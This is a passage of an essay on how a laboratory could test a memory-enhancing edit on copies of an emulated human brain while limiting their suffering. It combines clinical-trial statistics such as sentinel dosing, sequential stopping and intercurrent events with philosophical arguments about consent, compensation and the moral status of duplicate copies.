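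The agency expects researchers to use sentinel dosing, which means starting each new group with one person on the drug, or with one on the drug and one on placebo. The researchers watch these first subjects for a period that depends on the drug and how much they know about it, then review all the data before treating the rest of the group. For healthy volunteers, the stopping rules must apply if anyone has a serious reaction, or if two people in the same group have severe but non-serious reactions. Researchers may not repeat a dose that has triggered a rule against going higher.

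Testers of emulations could start with one matched pair, an unedited copy and an edited one that serves as a sentinel. If the edit would make every variant collapse in the first week, only one copy collapses instead of seven. But if the edit harms a fifth of variants, a single sentinel will miss the problem four times out of five. Later copies still need monitoring because sentinels protect against common harms.

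A sentinel also gives no warning of a harm that starts after its observation period. The European Medicines Agency gives the example of researchers who choose the next dose from 48 hours of data and then see a serious problem on day 7. It wants researchers to consider everything that has happened to earlier groups before each later decision. Drug researchers lose weeks if they wait longer, but testers with fast hardware can let a sentinel finish a 20-week run within hours, so they have little reason to start the others sooner.

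The laboratory should begin with the tests on isolated patches and anaesthetized brains, and then give sentinels weak versions of the edit before the full one. Weak versions can reveal a threshold before the testers cross it. In the earlier seizure example, the dangerous edit raised the number of further spikes each spike triggers by 15 percent. A 5 percent increase would raise the average burst from 10 spikes to 18, and a 10 percent increase to 100. Testers who saw those figures would stop before reaching 15 percent.

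But testers can't rely on weak edits to measure subtler effects. If an edit at half strength has half the effect, they need four times as many copies to detect it. Some harms may also appear only at full strength. Linssen and Koene point out that engineers could change an emulation's parameters while it runs. Testers could therefore strengthen the edit gradually in the same copy. This would use fewer copies, but a low mood at full strength might be left over from the weeks at half strength.

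### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

A laboratory that plans 27 edited runs may have a clear answer after 10. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a way to check the evidence after every observation. The tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be if the edit were harmful than if it were harmless, and stops the series when this ratio is high or low enough.

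Suppose 5 percent of unedited copies injure someone in revenge during a standard run, and testers want to know whether an edit raises that rate to 20 percent. Each run with an injury multiplies the likelihood ratio by 20/5, or 4. Each run without one multiplies it by 80/95, or about 0.84. The testers reject the edit if the ratio reaches 16 and pass it if the ratio falls to 0.21. These limits keep the chance of rejecting a harmless edit below 5 percent and the chance of passing a harmful one below 20 percent.

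Testers can reject the edit if the first two runs both result in injury, and pass it if the first ten result in none. On average the series takes about 17 runs, whether or not the edit is harmful. A test that fixed the number of runs beforehand would need 27 for similar error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. Still, about one in six series would take more than 27 runs. The test assumes that testers already know the injury rate for unedited copies, and that the rate for edited copies is either 5 or 20 percent. If it is 10 percent, the evidence won't strongly favor either rate, and the series will tend to last longer.

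Group-sequential designs are less demanding, because testers check the results only a few times. If they used the ordinary 5 percent threshold at each of three checks, a harmless edit would have about an 11 percent chance of failing at least one. A common solution is to require very strong evidence at first and relax the requirement later. In *Increasing efficiency of preclinical research by group sequential designs* (2017), Neumann, Grittner and colleagues simulated an experiment with thresholds of 0.06, 1.51 and 4.71 percent after 12, 24 and 36 mice. When the treatment had a large effect (one standard deviation), the experiment used 31 mice on average and was almost as likely to detect the effect as one that always used 36. A 72-mouse version that could also stop when success looked unlikely used an average of 52 mice when the effect was large and 53 when there was none.

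These designs are the most widely used of the adaptive methods that *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* considers for trials on people. But when Neumann and colleagues searched the open-access literature from 2010 to 2014, they found only one article that explicitly described a sequential test of a treatment in rats or mice. They think the clearest drawback is having to wait for one stage's results before starting the next. Running emulations on fast hardware would remove most of that delay. Neumann and colleagues also want laboratories to use the savings to run larger experiments, since many animal studies are too small to be reliable. For emulations, larger experiments would give up some of the reduction in suffering but lower the risk of approving a harmful edit.

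Stopping early distorts the estimated effect, because a series is more likely to end when chance has exaggerated the result. In the 36-mouse simulation, the true effect was 1 standard deviation. Among experiments that reached significance, the median estimate was 1.09 with a fixed number of mice and 1.16 with early stopping. A laboratory can tolerate this bias if it only needs to decide whether to reject an edit, but it should not present the estimate to users as the size of the harm.

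Testers also have to base the decision to stop on the slowest outcome they care about. The memory edit raises scores from the first day, so a rule based only on memory would end the series before anyone saw a change in mood. If the laboratory is testing several strengths of the edit, it can drop one as soon as the harm is clear and continue with the others. *The Potential of Adaptive Design in Animal Studies* points out that assigning subjects to treatments unlikely to be informative wastes resources and raises ethical problems.

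### Relief on request

In trials of painkillers after surgery, some patients may receive a placebo, and researchers usually let anyone in too much pain ask for a proven drug, called rescue medication. The requests are useful data because, if the new painkiller works, patients who take it should ask for rescue less often, or later, than patients on placebo.

Testers could promise every copy that, if it finds its low mood unbearable, it can ask them to dampen the mood, remove the edit or pause the run. Its later scores would then reflect the relief as well as the edit, and testers would have to decide how to treat them. A presentation from EFSPI (2025), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, describes this problem for dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug. The company wanted to measure the change in patients' blood sugar over 24 weeks and proposed excluding all data collected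 after a patient started rescue medication. The reviewer for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added an analysis that included those data.

The two analyses answer different questions. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an international guideline, recommends that researchers choose between such questions before a trial starts. It calls events like a request for rescue "intercurrent events" and describes five ways to handle them. To see how much the choice matters, suppose testers rate the moods of 20 variants and their 20 unedited twins from 0 to 100 over six weeks. The twins stay at 65. Twelve variants stay at 60. The other eight average 50 over the first three weeks, fall to 30 and ask for relief, which lifts them to 70 by week six.

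| Strategy | How testers treat the eight variants | Result for the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use their final mood, 70 | Mood 1 point lower |
| Hypothetical | Estimate their mood without relief, say 30 | Mood 17 points lower |
| Composite | Count each request as a failure | 40% of variants fail, no twins do |
| While on treatment | Use their average mood before the request, 50 | Mood 9 points lower |
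| Principal stratum | Compare only copies that would never ask | Mood 5 points lower |

The treatment policy strategy suits an edit whose users will have the same relief available. The hypothetical strategy suits an edit whose users won't, but it requires guessing how the eight variants would have fared without relief. They might have recovered by themselves or become much worse. For the principal stratum strategy, researchers need to know who would have asked for relief under either treatment. They can't observe this in people, and the FDA warns against simply comparing the patients in each group who didn't ask. Testers can come close to observing it with matched copies, because they can watch the same mind with and without the edit.

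The FDA recommends reporting a treatment-policy result together with the proportion of people who used additional medication. Similarly, reporting that an edit lowered mood by 1 point would be grossly misleading if the report left out that 40 percent of the emulated minds asked for relief. A request to stop is also a finding, just as the FDA notes that being unable to tolerate a treatment may be evidence that it has failed. Fleming (2025) credits the guideline with starting important discussions about what trials are for, but regrets its influence on many trials.

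Tests of judgement need to show how a variant treats strangers while its mood is low, but testers shouldn't make it finish a questionnaire before they help. When it asks for relief, they could save a snapshot and relieve it immediately. They could then start a second copy from the snapshot, give it an hour of dilemmas, and relieve that copy too. This would replace the remaining three weeks of low mood with an hour, but someone would have to justify starting another unhappy copy. The test would also miss any changes in judgement that appear only after more weeks of low mood.

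Requests for help can also be an unreliable measure of distress. An edit that made people passive might lower their mood and stop them from asking for help. Copies might hide their distress if they thought a request would end their existence. Testers should therefore tell every copy in advance what will happen if it asks for help, and keep recording mood in those that don't ask.

### Checking whether dampening changes the answer

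If testers dampen most copies, the few left undampened are rarely enough to check whether dampening changes the edit's effect. Testers would run four groups, edited and unedited, with and without dampening, to measure the interaction between the edit and the dampening. An interaction is much harder to measure than an average effect.

The reason, as Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), is that an interaction is a difference between two differences. Suppose there are N copies in total and the noise has standard deviation σ. To find the edit's average effect, testers compare half the copies with the other half, and the standard error is 2σ/√N. To find the interaction, they calculate the edit's effect separately with and without dampening and subtract one from the other. Each of the four averages comes from only a quarter of the copies,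 so the standard error doubles to 4σ/√N. Halving the standard error takes four times as many copies, so an interaction as large as the average effect needs four times the sample, and one half as large needs sixteen times. If a test needs 126 copies to detect the average effect, it needs 504 or 2,016 to detect these interactions.

A check with too few copies will usually look reassuring whatever the truth is. A test with 80 percent power for the average effect has only 10 percent power for an interaction half as large. When such a test does find a significant interaction, its estimate is on average more than three times too high. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes another common mistake, concluding that two effects differ because one is significant and the other isn't. Testers would make this mistake if they found a significant effect only in undampened copies and took this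 as proof that dampening had hidden something.

In the earlier example, blocking the path through mood reduced the edit's effect from 5 points to 1. Detecting that 4-point interaction with noise of 10 would take 196 copies in each of the four groups. But the laboratory needs only 63 undampened edited copies to measure the edit's real effect directly. For a single edit, the check would cause more suffering than it could prevent.

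Matching reduces the number of copies the check needs. Testers could start four copies from each snapshot, one for each group. If all four scores had a correlation of 0.9, 20 such sets would be enough, but with a correlation of 0.5, they would need 98. A direct test takes 7 undampened edited copies, also at a correlation of 0.9. A check on 20 sets uses 20 such copies, so it would spare more than it used if it allowed the laboratory to dampen its tests of three later edits. Testers can reasonably hope for this when blocking bodily pain during a memory test, but it is unlikely when flattening mood during a test of judgement, because the next edit may affect mood quite differently. Even a good check can't prove that there is no interaction, so testers should report the largest interaction consistent with their data.

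### What each measure keeps

The table below lists the mitigations and designs. "Kept" means testers can still measure the outcome, "lost" means they can't, and "conditional" means they can measure it only if the condition in the last column holds. These ratings are judgements based on evidence and arguments about animals and people, because nobody has tested any of the mitigations or designs on an emulation.

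| Measure | Cognitive gain | Mood | Values | Judgement | Delayed change | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking bodily pain | Kept | Kept | Conditional | Conditional | Kept | Pain doesn't affect how copies think about harm |
| Holding mood level | Conditional | Lost | Conditional | Lost | Conditional | Copies still make an effort, and the outcome doesn't depend on mood |
| Anaesthetized or partial runs | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | |
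| Short runs | Kept | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | The change can begin within the run |
| Gentle surroundings | Kept | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | The edit's effect doesn't depend on strain, or users will live gently too |
| Cheerful volunteers only | Kept | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Users have similar temperaments |
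| Matched copies | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | |
| Sentinels and staged testing | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | |
| Sequential stopping | Kept | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | The stopping rule covers this outcome, and each run is long enough to show it |
| Relief on request | Kept | Kept | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Testers measure the outcome before relief |

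Anaesthetized and partial runs are still worth doing because they can reveal seizures and unstable software. Matched copies preserve information about every outcome, but the laboratory needs more pairs to detect delayed changes because the copies drift apart over time. Staged testing preserves all the information only because it ends with full runs at full strength.

### The memory edit from start to finish

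The laboratory begins with an isolated patch of cortex, before waking any copy. Dopamine lasts longer there, as the designers intended. The software is stable, and there are no seizures.

Next, the testers start a sentinel with the edit at quarter strength, alongside its unedited twin. They give both copies decent homes, jobs with ordinary frustrations, and a virtual painkiller for bodily injuries, but they don't dampen mood. The software pauses a run if a copy reports severe distress, and each copy knows that it can ask for relief without ending its run. Nothing goes wrong, so a second pair tries half strength and a third tries full strength, each for 20 subjective weeks. Around week seven, the full-strength variant becomes gloomy, but its twin doesn't. Under the rules the testers set in advance, moderate gloom in one copy isn't enough to stop the test.

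The testers now plan for a correlation of 0.5 by the later weeks, which requires 32 pairs. They round this up to 33 so that they can check the results after every 11. Each pair goes through different events, including quarrels, exhausting deadlines and some losses. A variant that asks for relief gets it immediately, and a copy from the saved snapshot answers the dilemmas. The testers count the requests and report them with the mood scores.

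If the edit's true effect on willingness to harm is half as large as the noise, the series will use about 28 pairs on average and have about an 80 percent chance of finding the effect. Suppose the memory gain is real, but the series finds that variants are more willing than their twins to harm strangers, and many variants have asked for relief. The laboratory then rejects the edit. If the designers make a new version that doesn't affect mood, its testing has to start again with the isolated patch. Even if the edit had passed, the laboratory would have needed more volunteers before selling it, because every copy so far came from one person.

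The main series used about 28 edited copies instead of the 63 originally planned. Some of them got relief before their runs ended, but the others had weeks of low mood so that the laboratory could find out what the edit does.

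## Whether the remaining suffering may be imposed

Even a careful test of the memory edit leaves some variants in low spirits for weeks. The testers have blocked bodily pain, matched the copies and promised relief on request, but they are still making people unhappy to learn something. Much of the relevant philosophy is about emulations built for work, or conscious machines in general, so it needs some adapting before it applies to copies of a volunteer.

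### The argument for testing with moods intact

A laboratory might defend itself as follows:

1. The edit may have hidden effects on mood or values that would harm many people if it came into wide use.
2. Only a test on copies with their feelings intact can reveal these effects.
3. The test would do far less harm than the effects would.
4. It is permissible to harm a few people when that is the only way to save many others from greater harm.

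If all this is true, the laboratory may run the test.

The premise about intact feelings holds only for some measurements. It supports leaving mood undampened in the runs that measure how copies treat strangers, but gives no reason to let a burned virtual hand hurt or to keep a variant miserable after it has answered the last dilemma.

A bigger gap in the argument is that people could choose not to use the edit. Then no user would be harmed and no copy would suffer. Some invented figures illustrate what a test adds. Suppose 100,000 people would use the edit, and each would gain 1 unit of benefit from a better memory. Suppose also that one such edit in ten has a hidden effect that does each user 20 units of harm, and that any test wrongly rejects 5 percent of harmless edits.

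| Policy | Average result for users |
|---|---|
| Sell the edit untested | 100,000 units worse off |
| Never use the edit | No change |
| Use it if it passes a test that catches 80% of harmful edits | 47,500 units better off |
| Use it if it passes a test that catches 29% of harmful edits | 49,400 units worse off |

The test that catches 80 percent of harmful edits beats both selling the edit untested and never using it, and the distress of a few dozen copies would barely change the total. A laboratory that dampened its 63 variants and added no more would catch only 29 percent, and it would do better not to use the edit. With these figures, a test has to catch at least 55 percent to be worth acting on. If the only humane test is weaker than that, the laboratory should drop the edit.

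But compared with never using the edit, the good test only gives users better memories. An edit that is never sold harms no users, so the laboratory can't rely on the premise about saving people from greater harm. It needs the much bolder premise that it may make a few people suffer so that many others can enjoy a benefit. Someone might accept harming one person to save a thousand lives and still refuse to harm one so that a thousand could remember more phone numbers. The argument is stronger for an edit that prevents dementia in emulated people, because some of them would develop it if the edit went unused.

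The laboratory could reply that a less careful rival will sell the edit anyway. Bradley and Saad consider the same excuse from OpenMind, and point out that if every company acts on it, they create the race each of them fears. They admit that the ethics of such races is difficult, but think the leading company has a special duty not to contribute. The reply is stronger if people have already installed the edit. A test might then save them from real harm, but the laboratory should first examine those users, since they are already running the risk.

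Bradley and Saad distrust appeals to the greater good because, in many historical atrocities, one group harmed outsiders for its own benefit. But they don't think causing suffering is always wrong, since a runner's pain can make finishing a race more of an achievement and a painful treatment can prevent something worse. Emma's suffering is different because nearly all of it is avoidable and it isn't primarily for her benefit. The same is true of a variant's low mood, since the laboratory could avoid it by giving up the edit. By this standard, the test wrongs the variant unless something else, such as its consent, makes a difference.

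### The animal standard and the human standard

Committees that oversee animal research ask whether the knowledge is worth the harm, and they can let scientists withhold relief that would interfere with the results. European rules restrict this trade-off when suffering is severe and lasting, but moderately low mood would probably fall below that limit. A committee that applied these rules to emulated people could approve weeks of untreated low mood without asking any of the copies for consent.

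Research on people follows stricter rules. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, last revised in 2024, requires physicians to safeguard the health, well-being and rights of patients, including those who take part in research. Researchers must show that their goal is important enough to outweigh the risks, but the search for knowledge may never take precedence over a participant's rights and interests. Participants must give free and informed consent and may withdraw at any time without reprisal.

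These rules do allow researchers to give a placebo in place of a proven treatment if they have compelling methodological reasons and if going without the treatment adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm.

The human standard fits an emulated person better. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they run on and however they came into existence. If they are right, an emulated mouse should have the protection that a living mouse ought to have, and an emulated volunteer should have the protection of a human participant. Sandberg's rule leads to the same conclusion. Animal committees also have an excuse for not requiring consent, since nobody can ask a mouse for it, but testers can ask an emulated person.

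Restoring an emulation from a snapshot starts another copy without the bad memories, but the earlier copy has still lived through them. The ability to restore copies is therefore no reason to give them less protection. Bostrom and Shulman think that limited harm to a conscious character in computer entertainment might be justified where it would be permissible to treat a human or an animal the same way. They add that such cases may be rarer for digital minds, because it may be more practical to create ones that achieve the same goal without suffering. By that reasoning, we should demand more of people who test emulations because emulations are easy to change.

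Under the human standard, testers of the memory edit may leave a variant's low mood undampened as long as the variant agrees and the mood carries no risk of serious or lasting harm. They must give relief to a variant that asks for it, even an hour before the dilemmas the run was designed to present, so they will sometimes lose the result. An animal committee could let them finish the run anyway, but testers of people have to accept the loss or make the run tolerable enough for variants to stay.

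### Whose consent counts

People who agree to a painful experiment normally feel the pain themselves, which gives them a reason to consider the decision carefully. A volunteer who agrees to a scan lacks this reason, because she can be paid and leave while 28 edited copies of her live with the low mood.

Her consent would cover the copies if each of them were her, just as consent to surgery covers the person who wakes up afterwards. But it is hard to maintain that several copies are all her. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a machine destroys a person and builds two replicas elsewhere. Parfit concluded that he would be neither replica, although his relation to each would contain what fundamentally matters in ordinary survival. If he was right, the volunteer has reason to care about her copies much as she cares about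 her own future, but she is still consenting on behalf of other people.

Each copy, though, wakes up remembering that she agreed, and testers can ask whether she still does before they edit anything. If the software is deterministic, copies from one snapshot will give the same answer to the same question in the same surroundings, so testers need to wake only one. She may well change her mind, because she expected to go home and has found out that she is the one who stays. If she does, the laboratory shouldn't start the others.

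Asking before editing also avoids part of a problem that Bradley and Saad raise about Emma. OpenMind can't get her consent to the training that produces her consent, because the training has to come first. A volunteer's copy already has her own values, which come from an ordinary human life. But nobody can agree to their own creation, and once the copy can answer, she depends on the laboratory for everything, so refusing may look dangerous to her. Testers would have to promise and provide a decent life to any copy who refuses.

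Consent has to be informed as well. Bradley and Saad think Emma can't give informed consent, because OpenMind has to deceive her so thoroughly about her situation. Testing an edit takes less deception. A copy who knows that a quarrel is staged may not get angry, but she can agree beforehand to staged events within stated limits, without knowing which ones or when. She should know throughout that she is a copy in a test and how to leave it. Knowing this may make her behave better, and testers will have to allow for that.

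Bradley and Saad compare consent to a routine medical procedure with consent to giving a kidney to a stranger, which calls for much stronger evidence because the donor gets no medical benefit. A copy in an edit test is closer to the kidney donor, so the testers need strong evidence that she really agrees. Her consent would be easier to trust if she wanted the edit for herself and could keep it afterwards, because she would then have something to gain from the risk, much like a patient in a drug trial.

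Bostrom and Shulman warn that if there is demand for compliant minds, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass whose members have all agreed to everything. Laboratories would have a similar incentive to find one volunteer who agrees to any test and use copies of her for every test. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against creating minds that will probably suffer a great deal, even if those minds would be glad to exist. A laboratory that expects the full-strength edit to cause despair therefore shouldn't run it, even if the volunteer is willing.

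### Consent after the edit

Bradley and Saad note that Emma's consent at one point in her training doesn't guarantee her consent at another, because her psychology changes so much. The same worry applies more directly to a variant, because the testers have deliberately edited its mind and suspect that the edit affects its values.

A variant's refusal to continue should be enough to stop its run, but its agreement to continue should count only if an unedited mind agrees too. An edit could make a variant so compliant that it says it is happy to go on being miserable, so its agreement may be a symptom of the edit. A refusal may also be a symptom, as when the variant no longer sees why it should suffer for strangers, though the volunteer was glad to help them. Testers should still honor the refusal, because people can leave an experiment for bad reasons as well as good ones, and the misery is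 real whatever caused the refusal.

Bostrom and Shulman list a procedure that testers could use for this, in which an earlier saved state of a digital mind observes the effects of a later modification, then approves or vetoes it. Testers could wake a fresh copy from the snapshot and show it how the variant is doing, but the copy might find this distressing. Using the unedited twin as the judge would take fewer resources, since it already exists and has lived through the same events. If the twin thinks nobody should have to live like that, the testers should end the test and care for the variant. Removing the edit is a further step, which the variant may have good reason to refuse.

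A volunteer might try to bind her copies by asking the testers to ignore whatever a variant says in week nine. When people ask friends to hold them to a resolution, it is usually for their own good. Here the benefit goes to other people, and the variant who would suffer may not be the same person as the volunteer who made the promise. The World Medical Association gives participants the right to withdraw at any time, which rules out such a promise. If the edit has made the variant dangerous, that is still no reason to let it suffer, because testers can lift its mood without releasing it.

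An edit could also leave a variant too confused to decide anything. Under the same Declaration, people who can't consent may take part in research that won't benefit them only if the risk and burden are minimal, and researchers should respect any sign that a participant wants to stop. A confused and unhappy variant bears more than a minimal burden, so the testers should end its run and look after it.

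### Making up for it later

OpenMind could argue that Emma's life is good for her on balance, and that without the tests it realistically would not have created her. It could make sure the good in her life outweighs the bad by giving her a great deal of pleasure after the tests. A laboratory could make the same argument about its variants.

Bradley and Saad reply that later pleasure doesn't cancel a wrong. They quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says he couldn't justify punching a colleague in the nose by pointing out that he had once supported her large pay rise. Even if he later gave her something she considered worth the punch, he would still have wronged her.

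Consent makes a difference. Most people would judge the punch differently if the colleague had agreed beforehand to take it for a fee and could have ducked. So a happy life afterwards can't replace a variant's consent, but it can make consenting sensible.

The happiness also has to go to the copy that suffered. As Bradley and Saad say, a thief doesn't repair the wrong by giving a generous gift to a stranger. Copying makes this mistake easy. A laboratory might delete an unhappy variant, restore the snapshot and give the restored copy a wonderful year, but the deleted variant would get nothing.

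Bradley and Saad also doubt that companies would pay for compensation. They compare it to giving cows a happy life before slaughter, which is possible, but many people prefer cheaper meat. Fast hardware might make compensation less expensive for emulations. Bostrom and Shulman recommend that digital minds spend an overwhelming portion of their subjective time above the point where experience turns from bad to good, and no time far below it. Suppose a variant spends 13 weeks slightly below that point. If "overwhelming" means 95 percent, the variant needs a life of 260 weeks, or five years, and the rest of that life must be good. At a thousand times normal speed, this takes about 44 hours. But no number of good years would satisfy the recommendation if the variant had spent any time far below that point, in despair. And after five years the variant would be a contented person, whom the laboratory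 would have no good reason to switch off.

Promising to store variants is cheaper. Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing today's most advanced AI systems, using perhaps 0.1 percent of the budget for running them, so that someone could later revive them in better conditions. Bradley and Saad object that backups of Emma would at best reduce wrongful destruction while increasing wrongful creation. They also ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups.

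### Whether each extra copy is another victim

The harm of a test is also harder to count when all the copies come from one person. In the earlier example, dampening raised the number of variants from 63 to 252. Some people might think the 189 additional copies hardly matter, because they repeat much the same experience.

Kent imagines giving a dying woman a good life as an emulation, then running the same life many more times. One intuition is that the repeats add nothing, because the universe already contains that life. A weaker intuition is that they add something, but less than the same number of different lives would. Kent finds the weaker one hard to avoid. Bostrom and Shulman disagree with both, holding that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal.

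Variants that live through different events aren't exact repeats, but Kent extends the doubt to lives that are nearly identical. If a second identical life adds nothing, then a second life in which one pixel of the visual field is briefly a slightly different shade can't add much. On these grounds, a laboratory might hope that 252 similar bad months count as only a few.

That hope is weak, partly because Kent's examples are good lives. One reason he gives for preferring variety is fairness, since it seems unjust to give Alice many lives when many people could have one each. When the copies suffer, fairness is a reason to be concerned about them, because the laboratory is making one person's successors bear all the misery. It is also easier to believe that a second identical happy life is pointless than that a copy's despair adds nothing because another copy already feels it.

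Very similar copies are also of little use to the testers. In an unmatched test, if any two edited runs have scores with a correlation of r, then n runs reduce the noise only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent runs would. With r = 0.1, 252 runs are worth fewer than 10 independent ones, and with r = 0.9 they are worth about one. A copy different enough to restore the lost power will therefore usually be different enough to count as another victim. If testers want many copies to have the same bad weeks behind them, they can run those weeks once, save a snapshot and start all the copies from there. This spares the others from living through the weeks, but every result then depends on one history.

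Doubts about how to count duplicates affect estimates of the total harm but not the question of consent, because a copy has the same right to stop whether it is the only one or the 252nd.

### A ban, or better institutions

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, which would rule out such a test. He argues that nobody should risk increasing the total suffering in the universe without very good reasons, especially when the increase could be enormous and irreversible. Conscious machines might one day far outnumber people. He considers the risk incalculable, and therefore unethical to take, because there is no good theory of consciousness, or of suffering that would apply to any hardware.

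This argument counts against the memory edit, because a better memory is hardly a very good reason to create minds that may suffer. It also applies to later emulations, which the laboratory leaves out when it compares a few dozen unhappy copies with 100,000 users. A successful test would encourage people to make more emulations, and some of those would suffer too.

Metzinger would let the ban end early or continue past 2050, depending on what researchers learn. He admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be the first to create it. He also repeats a warning that a better understanding of suffering would help malicious people cause it. That warning applies to a laboratory's findings about which edits make people miserable.

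*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's proposal, as it stands, rests on a category error. Even if this is true of his claims about conscious machines in general, Sandberg's rule gives a separate reason for caution with emulations, because they copy the brains of people who can certainly suffer.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, objects that a ban would give up the benefits of emulation and might leave the work to unscrupulous people on a black market. His main concern is that emulations would depend on their makers for everything. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for a man called Balthasar, on condition that Balthasar can alter the child's moods and personality, or kill it, by remote control. Accepting is permissible in a world where everybody always does what justice requires, but not in a world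 of selfish and cruel people. In the real world, it depends on how well institutions restrain the people who hold such power.

Chomanski doubts that existing kinds of institutions would protect emulations. Interest groups could capture a licensing system, there is little solid evidence that ethics boards protect research participants, and several studies found that child protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. He would rather let emulations earn money to hire competing protection agencies, or let them choose which country to belong to, so that they don't depend on a single guardian.

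A variant in a 20-week test would struggle to hire such an agency, because it has no savings and on fast hardware its whole run is over within hours. An arrangement Chomanski mentions in a footnote would work better here. If emulation preserves personal identity, people could sign a contract with an agency before their scan. A volunteer could choose an agency with the power to pause any run and talk to the copy. For emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, Chomanski would let outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. The same rule could protect variants too confused to complain.

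Bostrom and Shulman criticize current AI training because no competent authority looks after the welfare of digital research subjects. They suggest that digital minds could serve as inspectors. These minds would have full access to a computer, report any crime, and then discard their memories of the inspection. Such an inspector could run as fast as the variant and notice its distress in time to help, which a human official could not.

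Inspectors and agencies can hold testers to a standard, but someone still has to decide what it should be. Bradley and Saad's objection applies even when nobody abuses their power, because a conscientious laboratory with honest inspectors would still be making copies unhappy for the sake of other people's memories. Chomanski's well-behaved Balthasar does what justice requires, but those requirements don't settle whether he may test a memory edit on the child. By the human standard, he would have to wait until the child was old enough to agree, and stop whenever the child asked.
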